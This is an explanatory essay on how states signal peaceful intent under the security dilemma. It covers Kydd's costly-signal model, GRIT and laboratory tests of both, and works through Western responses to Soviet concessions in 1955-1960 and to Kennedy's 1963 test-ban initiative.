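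Yoder doubts that leaders can often use tied-hands signals for reassurance, even though these penalize a state only if it breaks its word. Voters who dislike the rival are unlikely to punish a leader for going back on a concession to it, though they may well punish one who backs down from a threat. Allies might punish a broken promise, but only if they could do without the alliance.

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, holds that great powers are always under the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. Neither Montgomery's argument nor Yoder's supports quite so strong a claim. Yoder says reassurance is harder than signalling resolve but is possible under some conditions.

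### What words can do in the model

A statement of peaceful intent is a first round with α equal to zero, which is always below the window, so words alone prove nothing. Acharya and Ramsay's pessimistic model allows only cheap talk, so it doesn't contradict Kydd's.

*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, describes an exception in which a leader can reassure another without a costly signal. Two leaders are about to cooperate, and firms in their countries start spending money because they expect it. A leader who means to cheat may be unwilling to mislead those firms into wasting money. If so, a leader can show that he is honest just by saying that he intends to cooperate. For such statements to fully reveal leaders' intentions, firms must be under strong competitive pressure and their adjustments must be costly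 enough. Where markets are imperfect, firms must also prefer cooperation to the status quo. This would not help with a ruler who cares little about his own country's businesses, and other states may most want to identify that kind of ruler.

### When one side is growing stronger

In Kydd's game, the second round is the same as the first but with higher stakes, and the balance of power does not change between rounds. If a hostile state expected to be much stronger by the second round, it would gain more from exploiting the other state then, and so would have more reason to cooperate in the first.

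The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much. If successful exploitation in the second round is worth *G* to a hostile state instead of 2, and nothing else changes, the hostile state imitates unless α is at least *Gt*. The benign state's upper limit on α stays the same. With trust at one third, the window between the two limits closes when *G* reaches 6, three times the original value. With trust at 10%, it closes at 2.5.

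Yoder gives two reasons why a rising state's good behaviour is poor evidence of its intentions. While it is weak, stronger states constrain it, so it would behave well whatever it wanted. It also has a motive to hide any hostile aims, since revealing them would invite opposition that could stop its rise. His main example is China in the early 2000s, which showed little sign of wanting to overturn the existing order. Some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have acted the same way to avoid containment. A benign China could therefore do little to prove its intentions, and Washington hedged.

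Yoder and Haynes wrote in 2020 that reassurance is still possible in theory during power shifts. In a later, more guarded article, Yoder reports that signals in these models stay informative enough to avert preventive war between compatible states. He adds that when power shifts are large, signals often cannot fully distinguish compatible states from incompatible ones, and costly competition short of war follows.

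He describes two ways the declining state can respond. It can adopt a limited containment policy that it will not relax in return for good behaviour, so that a hostile rising state gains less by pretending to be peaceful. Or it can withdraw from a region and see what the rising state does once the constraint is gone, though this leaves the declining state worse off if the rising state turns out to be hostile.

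### The trouble with rewarding good behaviour

That advice is in tension with Osgood's plan, in which the initiator makes larger concessions as the rival responds. Haynes and Yoder (2024) explain why in *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*. The more reliably a state rewards cooperation and punishes its absence, the more reason a hostile rival has to cooperate, and the less that cooperation reveals about the rival's aims. A less reciprocal state learns more from a rival's cooperation, but it forgoes the cooperation it could have had from hostile states in the meantime. They illustrate this choice with British policy before the First World War.

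In Kydd's game, a receiver that rewarded a good first step only half the time would halve a hostile sender's expected reward. With trust at one third, the hostile sender would stop imitating honest senders at stakes of 0.33 instead of 0.67. The policy would also discourage honest senders, who hope for the same reward.

Which side of the trade-off matters more depends on what the state needs. If the balance of power is steady and the state can keep rewarding and punishing indefinitely, it may be enough that a hostile rival behaves well because it benefits from doing so. If the state is about to make a concession that it can't take back, or the rival will soon be too strong to punish, the state needs to know what the rival wants, and a long record of rewarded cooperation reveals little about that. Wheeler's worry about GRIT arises from the same problem, because the rule that protects the initiator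 from a rival that cheats early also gives a patient rival a reason to wait before cheating.

### Four questions to ask of a signal

1. Would a hostile sender find it dearer than a benign one? It will if the thing given up is useful mainly for exploiting the receiver, on an issue that the receiver actually fears for.

2. Can the receiver see it? Kydd's players observe each other's first move perfectly. A hostile government that can arm in secret while appearing to disarm keeps its first-round advantage and wins the receiver's trust as well. Inspection reduces this risk, but it can also expose an honest government's weak points, which is one reason Yoder gives for the rarity of arms control.

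3. Are the stakes neither trivial nor ruinous? The answer depends on how much trust there is when the sender acts. With these payoffs, a step with stakes of 0.5 separates the two types when trust is 20%. It is too cheap when trust is one third, and too dangerous when trust is 10%. A concession that failed in one decade may therefore work in another.

4. Can it be undone? Troops that can return within a week cost a hostile sender only a week's opportunity, so the true stakes are smaller than they look. Scrapped weapons bind the sender for as long as it would take to rebuild them, which offers some protection if power is shifting. They also leave a benign sender exposed for just as long if it has misjudged its rival.

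## Laboratory and survey tests of both theories

Osgood's plan and Kydd's model both depend on how people respond to a concession. Since the 1960s, psychologists and political scientists have tested both in games played for points or small sums of money.

### Osgood's plan against a scripted opponent

The usual GRIT experiment is a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated over many rounds. The experimenters replace one of the two players with a fixed script and count how often the other player cooperates.

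Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 individuals and 32 groups play 30 rounds each against a scripted opponent. The GRIT script made a general statement of intent, announced its specific choices and retaliated to some extent when players exploited it. The comparison scripts included a competitive one that used its announcements to deceive and one that played tit-for-tat. This design compares whole policies, so if players cooperate more with GRIT than with tit-for-tat, the reason could be the statement of intent, the announcements or the way the script retaliates.

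In a Prisoner's Dilemma every player has a hostile actor's incentives, so these experiments can show whether concessions draw cooperation from someone tempted to cheat, but not whether two benign rivals can recognise each other. A player may also cooperate in the tenth round only because twenty more are to come, so that cooperation is little evidence of what he would do in the last round.

Tit-for-tat, in which a player matches the other side's moves, is hard to improve on. Pruitt, Crocker and Hanes, in *Influence Strategies*, review the research on reciprocity and judge matching to be very effective at drawing cooperation. In a bargaining experiment by Komorita and Esser, players conceded most to an opponent who matched their concessions, less to one who always conceded, and least to one who never did. McGillicuddy, Pruitt and Syna found a likely reason in their own study, where negotiators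 rated a matching opponent as stronger than a soft one and fairer than a tough one.

How well matching works depends on the other player's motives, which a government in a security dilemma does not know. Kuhlman and Marshello distinguished players who wanted to earn as much as possible, players who also cared about their partner's earnings, and players who wanted to beat their partner. Matching worked best on the first group. Constant cooperation worked better on the caring players, presumably because matching punished them too quickly for an occasional lapse. Matching failed with the competitive players.

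Matching also has the defect described earlier, that two players who have stopped cooperating go on punishing each other. Komorita and Mechling found that matching was more effective after a period of unconditional cooperation, and that longer periods helped more, up to the ten rounds they tried. This supports Osgood's rule that the initiator should persist without a reply. However, the initiator in the experiment lost only a few points a round by persisting, and a government that persisted for ten rounds of troop withdrawals would lose much more.

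Bixenstine and Gaebelein instead tested a script that was slow to punish and slow to forgive. It retaliated 60% of the time after a player's first betrayal, 80% after the second and always after the third, and it returned to cooperation at the same pace. Players cooperated more with this script than with immediate tit-for-tat. A script that was slow to punish but quick to forgive did badly, because players could exploit it for a while and then restore its cooperation with a single cooperative move.

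Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory experiments and studies of dealings between nations. Both kinds of evidence favoured general reciprocity, with unilateral concessions to break out of mutual competition. This strategy is close to Osgood's plan but gives unilateral steps the smaller role of starting a process that reciprocity then sustains.

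### Which of Osgood's rules have support

Announcement has some of the clearest support. Pruitt and colleagues cite two experiments by Svenn Lindskold and co-workers in which players reciprocated more when the other side explained its concession as an attempt to start mutual cooperation. The explanation makes the concession more noticeable and rules out less flattering readings, such as weakness or an attempt to curry favour.

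The evidence on proportionate retaliation is mixed. Other work by Lindskold suggests that punishment works best when it matches the offence exactly. In one experiment, the opponent retaliated against a player's penalty and then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. At first, players cooperated more if the retaliation had equalled their own penalty than if it had been five or twenty points. The advantage soon faded, presumably because the opponent kept its promises even when players exploited them. An opponent that had not retaliated did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally. In another experiment, 120 players faced either a GRIT script or one that combined GRIT with tit-for-tat, and adding tit-for-tat brought no advantage.

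People reciprocate generosity more fully when it has cost the giver more, because, according to Pruitt and colleagues, it looks more genuine. This favours Kydd's costly steps over the nearly free ones that Osgood allowed as openers. People also reciprocate most when the giver is more powerful than they are, less when the two are equal, and least when the giver is weaker. This supports Osgood's advice that initiators keep their means of retaliation. It is less encouraging for a weaker rival, whose concessions may look like a plea for mercy even when they are sincere.

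The four remaining elements of Osgood's plan are a long series of steps that does not depend on replies, variety among those steps, an open invitation to reciprocate, and a shift to matching the other side's moves after the first phase. Pruitt and colleagues think these suggestions make sense but call the research evidence for them "not substantial". These elements make up much of the difference between Osgood's plan and tit-for-tat with a friendly opening.

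Gradual increases in risk have better support. In most of these games, a player who cooperates has to risk the full amount. Six later experiments let players decide separately how much to risk and whether to cooperate. Players cooperated more than in similar games without that choice, and in some cases cooperation averaged about 95%. The GRIT strategy helped players build a relationship even when neither trusted the other at the start, and the experimenters concluded that cooperation led to trust and not the other way round. This is encouraging for Osgood's plan, which had to work between governments that did not trust each other. The experiments do not settle Wheeler's worry about partners who behave well only until the stakes are high, since a partner with many profitable rounds ahead has reason to behave well whatever his intentions.

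### Kydd's game played for dollars

That worry applies directly to Kydd's model, because it ends with a round in which a hostile player has no reason left to pretend. Yoder and Haynes ran the model as a game at Purdue University with 321 players, nearly all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games each.

For each game, a computer paired the players at random and made each one benign or hostile. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

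| Outcome for the player | Benign player earns | Hostile player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Player arms, partner restrains | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both arm | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Player restrains, partner arms | $0.00 | $0.00 |

These are the payoffs from the earlier tables converted into money, so the stakes window derived from them applies here too. The first round paid the same amounts multiplied by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. Before the second round, each player saw what the partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize and said how confident they were in the guess.

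Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose settings that favoured cooperation. In early trials with trust at one third, players cooperated far less than the model predicted, so they added two higher levels of trust. With the final settings, the model predicted that benign players would restrain themselves in the first round in 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and that every pair of benign players would end in mutual restraint in 14 of them. Yoder and Haynes reasoned that if the model failed even under such favourable conditions, it would be unlikely to explain the behaviour of governments.

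The signal worked in the direction Kydd described. Benign players restrained themselves about equally often at stakes of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and less often above that. Hostile players restrained themselves much less often as soon as the stakes rose from 0.2 to 0.4, so the gap between the two types was widest at intermediate stakes.

At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of cooperative signals came from benign players. Such a signal was weak evidence that its sender was benign, because with three trust levels centred on one half, about half of all players would have been benign anyway. At the highest stakes, nearly 85% of cooperative signals came from benign players. A partner's restraint also raised players' stated trust more when the stakes were higher.

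Pairs of benign players were most likely to reach mutual restraint in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate. At low stakes the signal gave too little evidence of benign intent, and at high stakes too few players risked sending it. The pattern appeared even when trust was two thirds, a level at which, in theory, benign players would keep cooperating without a signal.

### How often benign players failed

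The size of the effect was much less encouraging. Across all trust levels, mutual restraint between benign players peaked at just over 40%, when stakes were 0.6. With trust at two thirds, it peaked at 54%, when stakes were 1. With trust at one third, between 60% and 80% of benign pairs failed to achieve mutual restraint at stakes from 0.4 to 1. Those stakes include 0.8 and 1, at which benign players in Kydd's model should always identify each other.

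A pair fails if either player arms, so individual players showed restraint more often than pairs succeeded. If partners had chosen independently, a 54% success rate for pairs would mean that 73% of players showed restraint. Even so, some players gave up money out of caution. With trust at two thirds and first-round stakes of 0.6, a benign player could expect $0.91 from showing restraint in the first round and only $0.65 from arming, given how the other players behaved. Under conditions where restraint was the better choice, benign players still armed in the first round 43.4% of the time.

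Fear of loss may explain part of this, and the dollar payoffs may not exactly match what players cared about. Yoder and Haynes also found that beliefs differed between benign players who had restrained themselves in the first round and those who had armed when restraint was the better choice. After seeing a partner show restraint, the first group's trust rose by 25 percentage points on average and the second group's by 19. The first group guessed the partner's type correctly 79% of the time, and the second 65%. The players who armed were thus both more suspicious and worse at reading the signal, and their behaviour did not change meaningfully as they played more games.

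A few such players can make caution sensible for everybody else. The earlier threshold of one half assumed that every benign partner restrains. If a quarter of them arm whatever they have seen, the required trust rises to two thirds, and if 40% do, to 83%. The stakes window assumes that benign players respond correctly to a signal, so it overstates what signals can achieve among people who sometimes do not.

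The results also weaken Kydd's view that a failed attempt at reassurance suggests that one side is hostile. When a benign player with trust at two thirds does not end in mutual restraint under the best conditions in the experiment, there is still a 48% chance that the partner was benign, assuming hostile players always arm in the last round. With trust at one third, the chance is about a quarter. A government that treated every failure as proof of hostility would often be wrong, and most often where cooperation had looked most likely.

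Yoder and Haynes conclude that their experiment does not support the offensive realists' worst-case rule as a theory of rational conduct, since many players took the risk and did better for it. But the pessimists' view fits a good part of the data as a description of how some people behave. Joshua Kertzer and Kathleen McGraw similarly found, in a survey experiment with ordinary citizens, that some people are disposed to worst-case thinking and others are not. If leaders vary as much, the success of a concession depends partly on who receives it, and the sender can do little about that.

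### Cheap words and small costs

Yoder and Haynes allowed their players no messages, so they left out the part of Osgood's plan with the clearest laboratory support. People give messages some weight, though in theory they should not, because an insincere player can send the same message as a sincere one. In an experiment based on a model of arms races by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, players who could communicate chose arms-race strategies less often, even with payoffs for which an arms race was the only equilibrium without communication. Either some players dislike lying or some believe what they hear. A government cannot count on an adversary to do the same, but the result suggests that an announcement may make a costly step more effective.

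Quek tested whether a signal's credibility rises in proportion to its cost. In experiments on the four kinds of cost, signals with a low sunk, tied-hands or instalment cost were no more credible than signals that cost nothing, and their credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs, which the sender recovers by keeping its word, raised credibility even when they were low.

Quek's theory is mainly about showing resolve, so these results apply to reassurance only by analogy. If they carry over, a series of small concessions might not reassure the other side until one was large enough, and Osgood's early steps would have to rely on their announcements. Purdue's players showed no such threshold, but their smallest step already put a fifth of the full stakes at risk. A recoverable cost, such as a deposit with a neutral party that the sender gets back when the promised withdrawal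 is complete, would be cheaper than a large concession.

Few experiments deal directly with reassurance between rivals. Besides their own, Yoder and Haynes mention a survey experiment by Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun on psychological bias, and a laboratory study by Quek on audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public promise. The evidence for Kydd's mechanism therefore comes largely from one set of sessions at one university.

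### From students to leaders

Yoder and Haynes argue that using students as subjects strengthens their main result. Students presumably reason less strategically than foreign policy officials, so if students send and read signals roughly as Kydd described, officials should too. They acknowledge that the same argument weakens their pessimistic findings, because officials, if they are more rational, may reassure each other more often than the students did. However, many of the students were economics majors, who likely understood the incentives better than most people would.

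Professional experience does not always make people behave more as theory predicts. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz gave the same policy scenarios to students and military officers and found that the officers were less willing to do nothing and collected less information. Neither habit would help a rival trying to send a careful signal. Yoder and Haynes reply that such differences are less likely to arise in their abstract game than in a realistic scenario.

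The laboratory also removes several difficulties that governments face. Players saw exactly what their partners had done, while governments have to rely on intelligence and inspectors. Players also knew the probability that a partner was benign, which governments never know. They had no allies or voters, and the most they could lose in a second round was a dollar. The cooperation rates at Purdue may therefore be higher than great powers would achieve. However, governments can talk, negotiate the size of a step and try again with the same rival, which the players could not do.

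Citizens are a better sample for studying the public pressure on leaders. They do not decide whether to withdraw an army, but the leader who does has to answer to them, and rivals know it. In an experiment by Wall that Pruitt and colleagues describe, people were more willing to return favours from a representative whose constituents were tough. One reading is that they saw no chance of getting further concessions from such a representative for nothing. A leader whose public distrusts the rival may therefore find it harder to make concessions, but the rival may be more likely to return them.

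## Soviet concessions the West did not return, 1955-1960

In the years after Stalin's death, Soviet leaders began taking steps of the kind Osgood would later recommend. They gave up occupied territory, accepted Western figures for disarmament and cut their army by about two million men. The West answered the first of these concessions with a summit meeting and the others with little more than polite words.

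### Austria as a test set in advance

After the Second World War, American, British, French and Soviet troops each occupied part of Austria. The Allies had agreed in 1943 to restore its independence, as John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, reminded senators (CVCE 2001), but talks on a treaty took almost nine years.

Six weeks after Stalin died in March 1953, Eisenhower (1953) told the new Soviet leaders in *The Chance for Peace* that he cared nothing for rhetoric and wanted deeds. He gave signing an Austrian treaty and releasing the prisoners the Soviet Union still held from the war as examples of deeds that would be "impressive signs of sincere intent".

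The Soviet government at first failed the test. At a conference in Berlin in early 1954, according to Time's *Foreign News* section, the Austrians were ready to pay $150 million for German property that the Soviet Union had seized, and to let it exploit 60% of their oil. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then demanded that occupying troops stay until the powers had signed a German peace treaty and settled the future of Trieste. Dulles suspected that Moscow wanted to prolong the occupation of Austria because it was the legal ground for keeping Soviet armies in Hungary and Romania.

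In April 1955 Soviet leaders changed course and offered to withdraw from Austria if it became neutral. The foreign ministers signed the Austrian State Treaty on 15 May. *The U.S. and the Making of the Austrian State Treaty* (Austria in USA) dates the Austrian parliament's neutrality law to 26 October, after the occupation troops had gone.

The Soviet withdrawal from Austria does well on the four questions drawn from Kydd's model. Anyone could see whether the troops had left, and bringing them back would have meant an open invasion. Eisenhower had named the withdrawal as a test two years earlier, so he could not easily dismiss it. A government planning to attack or intimidate Western Europe would also have given up a useful forward position by leaving. Bischof (1992), in *The Anglo-American Powers and Austrian Neutrality, 1953–1955*, calls it the first substantial Soviet concession to the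 West in Europe since the war, and considerably risky for the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe. Dulles saw the same risk, predicting in a broadcast on 17 May that people in the satellite countries would want to dance in the streets too.

The Soviet withdrawal from Austria did not prove benign intent. Western troops left as well, and neutrality kept Austria out of NATO. The Warsaw Pact, signed the day before the treaty, gave Moscow a new basis for keeping troops in Hungary and Romania. Eisenhower told his advisers that Germany was "the real target" of the move, because the Soviet Union wanted West Germans to prefer neutrality to NATO. Later Soviet policy gave his view some support. Mueller, in *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence*, uses Russian and Western archives to show how Moscow presented Austria as a showcase for the benefits of neutrality for a Western state.

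### What Austria bought

Eisenhower had set conditions for attending a summit with the Soviet Union, according to Bécsi Napló's *70 years Austrian State Treaty*. Two months after the treaty was signed, he met the Soviet, British and French leaders at Geneva, the first such meeting since 1945. On 21 July he proposed Open Skies, a plan for the two superpowers to exchange blueprints of their military installations and photograph each other's territory from the air. Soviet leaders rejected it as spying. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of attempts at nuclear cooperation between great powers, counts the proposal as a failure.

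The foreign ministers returned to Geneva that autumn to discuss Germany, European security and disarmament. Dulles told Americans afterwards, in a broadcast reported by Time, that the meeting "didn't get us anywhere at all". The Austrian example also had not kept West Germany out of NATO, which it had joined on 9 May.

Larson (1987), in *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty*, treats the treaty as tacit cooperation between the superpowers and finds that it resembles GRIT more than tit-for-tat. The Oregon Daily Emerald's *Hope Held for New Dawn of Peace* (1955) reported that Dulles attributed the softer Soviet attitude mainly to strong and persistent Western pressure, and was by no means convinced that the Russians had "got religion". On Larson's account, the West should have answered the treaty with a concession, while on Dulles's it should have applied more pressure.

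A second withdrawal attracted less notice. In September 1955 Moscow agreed to return Porkkala, a naval base within artillery range of Helsinki that it had leased from Finland in 1944 for fifty years. The Finns recovered it in January 1956. Soviet leaders urged the United States to close its own bases abroad, but it did not. Leaving Porkkala was as visible as leaving Austria and about as hard to reverse. But it had not been on Eisenhower's list, and the base had posed little threat to the countries whose trust Moscow needed to win.

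### The disarmament proposal of May 1955

On 10 May 1955, five days before the Austrian State Treaty was signed in Vienna, the Soviet delegation at the United Nations disarmament talks in London proposed a plan that accepted force levels the West had put forward in 1952. The United States, the Soviet Union and China would each keep between 1 and 1.5 million men, and Britain and France 650,000 each. The plan also provided for international control posts at ports, railway junctions and airports to give warning of a surprise attack. It also called for an end to foreign bases, which would have required the United States to give up far more than the Soviet Union.

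The American delegation at first welcomed the shift, but in September the United States placed a reservation on every disarmament position it had taken before the summit. The following March it proposed a first-phase limit of 2.5 million men for each superpower, according to a chronology in ICAAD's online archive of nuclear documents. American forces then numbered about 2.8 million, so the limit would have required only a small reduction. In May the Western powers repeated that a strong control organisation, with rights of aerial inspection, had to operate from the outset.

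Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concludes from declassified American documents that the two sides had come close to agreement on the main terms by May 1955, but that Washington did not want a treaty. In his view the game was Deadlock, in which a player prefers mutual arming to mutual restraint. If, for example, such a player values exploiting its rival at 3, mutual arming at 2, mutual restraint at 1 and being exploited at 0, it arms even when it is certain that the rival will restrain itself, so greater trust does not change its choice.

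A receiver that prefers an arms race is a more serious problem for Osgood and Kydd than a signal that fails to convince, because both assume that the receiver would cooperate if it trusted the sender. The United States had some reason to prefer the arms race, since the nuclear balance was heavily in its favour. But its preference may have come partly from distrust. Officials who expected the Soviet Union to cheat would prefer continued arming to a treaty, and a long series of convincing signals might still have changed their minds. Evangelista puts more weight on domestic coalitions that wanted arms than on the mental barriers that Osgood hoped to remove. His account and Larson's are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the West wanted Soviet troops out of Austria and had to give up little in return, whereas disarmament would have meant giving up a military advantage.

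### Two million fewer soldiers

| Announced | Size of the cut | Period |
|---|---|---|
| August 1955 | 640,000 | By the end of 1955 |
| May 1956 | 1.2 million | By May 1957 |
| January 1958 | 300,000 | During 1958 |
| January 1960 | 1.2 million | Up to two years; suspended in July 1961 |

In a January 1960 speech, Nikita Khrushchev, by then the dominant Soviet leader, said the armed forces had shrunk from 5.76 million men in 1955 to 3.62 million in 1958. Evangelista notes that Western analysts generally accept his figures, so the first three cuts appear to have been real.

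The second cut came close to Osgood's method because Moscow announced it in advance, set a deadline and did not make it depend on a reply. *No Possibility of War*, a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, describes a broadcast in which the Soviet prime minister, Nikolai Bulganin, said that his country had begun disarming unilaterally and hoped the West would follow. The New York Times reported that his letter to Eisenhower implied further Soviet cuts if the United States reduced its forces without waiting for agreement on inspection.

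Western governments had known for weeks that the Soviet cut would be announced, yet Time's *Foreign News* section called their response "confused, contradictory and uncertain". A New York Times editorial, reprinted in Taiwan Today's *Foreign Press Opinion* (1956), called the cut a "dramatically staged gesture" aimed at propaganda, but said it would welcome the reduction if it showed that Moscow was abandoning Stalin's policy of force.

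At a press conference on 23 May, Eisenhower (1956, *The President's News Conference*) compared the Soviet troop cut to his own "New Look" of 1953, which had relied more on new weapons and less on manpower. He said the Russians were sending men they did not need back to industry and would still have 115 divisions. The three air divisions they were disbanding might contain two or three hundred of their 20,000 aircraft, or 1 to 1.5%. He would have said "now we are getting something" if they had given up 375 modern submarines.

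Eisenhower was applying the test of a costly signal. Submarines that could cut the Atlantic supply lines would be worth more to a government planning war than to one that was not, while surplus infantry would not be. Suppose that trust, the probability that the Soviet government was benign, stood at 20%, and that nine in ten benign governments and eight in ten hostile ones would have sent those soldiers home to save money. The announcement should then have raised trust only to 22%. If nine in ten benign governments but only three in ten hostile ones would have left Austria, that withdrawal should have raised trust from 20% to 43%, still short of the one half needed for restraint in the earlier tables. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a reasonable observer could see the Austrian withdrawal as reason to go to Geneva without seeing the troop cuts as reason to disarm.

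Eisenhower (1956), in his August *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, welcomed the Soviet cut and noted that American forces had also shrunk since 1945, except during the Korean War. But he doubted that reductions governments made in their own national interests would do much to remove fear. He offered no cut in return and again asked for aerial inspection.

The White House also worried about the effect on Congress. *Pre-press conference briefings* (1956), staff notes for Eisenhower from the day he met reporters, suggests that the Soviet announcement had influenced a House committee's decision to cut $1.1 billion from foreign military and economic aid. A concession that weakened support for Western defence could help a hostile Soviet government as much as a benign one, which gave the West another reason to discount it.

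### Khrushchev's own reasons

In a secret note of 8 December 1959, Khrushchev proposed to his colleagues in the party leadership that they cut the armed forces by another 1 to 1.5 million men, whether or not other countries did the same (*Copy of a Note from N. S. Khrushchev*, 1959). He argued that missiles and hydrogen bombs made a huge army irrational, that maintaining it held back the economy, and that the cut would raise Soviet prestige. He expected to gain if the West did not follow, since large armies would then drain Western budgets. Eisenhower's 1956 explanation was therefore largely correct for the 1960 cut, and probably for the earlier ones.

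Yet Khrushchev also described the security dilemma. He wrote that the Soviet Union's terrible weapons, combined with the largest army in the world, frightened even "the honest people" in the West, who wanted disarmament but suspected that Soviet proposals were a trick. He argued that a real reduction would strengthen those people and weaken their militarist opponents' argument. He was writing to colleagues in secret, so this was not propaganda for foreigners.

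The rest of the note, in which Khrushchev boasted that Soviet missiles could wipe European countries off the face of the earth, would have reassured Western readers less. He also suggested part-time divisions that could fly to Germany within days of a signal. His confidence may have been partly for show. Evangelista observes that Soviet supporters of arms control often had to argue from strength to persuade critics at home. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths had no access to such documents when they concluded, in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament* (1965), that a real interest in disarmament and a tactical wish to relax tension could produce the same conduct, and that outsiders could not be certain how the two were related.

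### Dulles and the image of the enemy

Dulles went further than Eisenhower. Asked in May 1956 whether he would prefer the Soviet soldiers to stay in uniform, he said he would rather have them standing guard than making atomic bombs. By that reasoning, a cut in the army was a threat, although a larger army would have been one too.

Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, studied Dulles as an example of a decision-maker who acts on his image of an enemy rather than on the enemy itself. Holsti found in Dulles's public statements that the friendlier Dulles judged Soviet behaviour to be, the more he attributed it to weakness or failure, while his general opinion of the Soviet government hardly changed. To such an observer, no concession is good evidence of friendly intentions, because he expects a hostile but weakened rival to make it too. This is a more stubborn form of the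 habit that Osgood called psycho-logic.

Holsti's finding does not show that Dulles was wrong about any particular concession, and the 1959 note partly supports his view of the troop cuts. Dulles also did not decide policy alone. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that Dulles and Eisenhower revised their view of the Soviet Union in 1956, though only after three years of change there. Dulles's image of the enemy probably delayed an American response more than it prevented one.

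### Hungary and Berlin

Soviet conduct elsewhere gave the West better grounds for doubt. In early November 1956 Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary, and within two weeks Moscow called for a new disarmament conference, as Papers Past's *Russia Calls for New Arms Talks* reported. According to RallyPoint's *Soviet Union Announces Troop Reduction*, Khrushchev's announcement in January 1958 that he would cut 300,000 men had little effect on American policy, partly because officials remembered Hungary. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin.

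Hungary and Berlin came too late to explain the American retreat from the disarmament proposal in 1955 or the scepticism about the troop cut in May 1956. Doubters in that period had to rely on Stalin's record and the Soviet suppression of an East German uprising in June 1953. By 1958, however, a cautious American government had good reason to be suspicious of the later cuts, regardless of Dulles's habits of mind.

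Hungary and Berlin also suggest different motives. In Hungary the Soviet Union used force to keep what it already held, which is compatible with not wanting to attack the West. The Berlin ultimatum demanded something the West held. It also broke Osgood's rule against mixing concessions with threats, and it made the troop cut announced fourteen months later much harder to read as reassurance.

### The end of the cuts

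Khrushchev had told his colleagues that a gradual reduction was safe because they could watch how events developed and had up to two years to complete it. The gradual pace also made the reduction a weaker signal, since he could stop at any point. On 8 July 1961 he suspended the reductions and said that the Western build-up over Berlin had "compelled" him to act, according to Real Time 1960s' *Tough Talk from Khrushchev*. Later that month Kennedy asked Congress for more troops and more money for defence. In August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, and Soviet-American relations did not thaw until 1963.

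## Kennedy's test halt and the summer of 1963

The superpowers had tried restraint without a treaty once before, on nuclear testing. In March 1958 the Soviet Union offered to stop if the United States and Britain did, and after seven months of hurried tests all three stopped. The pause lasted nearly three years, but CNA classes it as a success that ended in failure because the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Western governments then refused any further moratorium that they could not police.

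Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, use the conference records to trace the talks on a permanent test ban. The two sides disagreed over how many times a year inspectors could visit the sites of suspected underground explosions. Khrushchev offered two or three visits, while Kennedy wanted eight to ten and later seven. In late April 1963 the Soviet negotiator called the debate "a sheer waste of time".

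### The speech and the first replies

In his *American University Commencement* address of 10 June, Kennedy (1963) asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude to the Soviet Union. He praised Russian achievements, recalled the 20 million or more Soviet dead of the Second World War, and described a cycle in which "suspicion on one side breeds suspicion on the other". He then announced that talks on a test ban would soon open in Moscow, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. The pledge did not interrupt any testing, since neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962, and it did not cover underground tests.

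*Izvestia* printed the speech in full, as Edward Murrow told Kennedy that week in his *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency* (1963). Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, adds that Soviet engineers turned off their radio jammers so that citizens could hear it on the Voice of America. Clemens and Griffiths date the end of the jamming to May and June, so part of that concession may have come before the speech. On 15 June Khrushchev praised the speech in *Pravda*. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, he also ordered a halt to strategic bomber production that day. The Soviet government paused its nuclear tests but never formally announced a halt.

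On 20 June the two governments signed the agreement for a hotline, a direct communications link between Moscow and Washington. The Soviet delegate had accepted the American proposal on 5 April, before Kennedy's speech, and Kennedy mentioned the planned line in the speech, although its admirers often list the agreement as a Soviet reply.

On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev publicly backed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. He dropped an earlier demand for an uninspected halt to underground tests, but also asked for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. After the first day the Soviet side pressed less for the non-aggression pact, and Khrushchev instead got a promise that the three governments would consult their allies about it. The negotiators initialled the test ban treaty on 25 July, and the governments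 signed it on 5 August. Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that Kennedy's speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

### The autumn

The United States resumed underground testing almost as soon as it had signed the test ban treaty. On 4 September Moscow broadcast a protest by the president of the World Peace Council, a body sympathetic to the Soviet Union. Clemens and Griffiths understand that Soviet news agencies then received orders to drop the protest. Soviet media seem to have left the American tests alone until 12 October.

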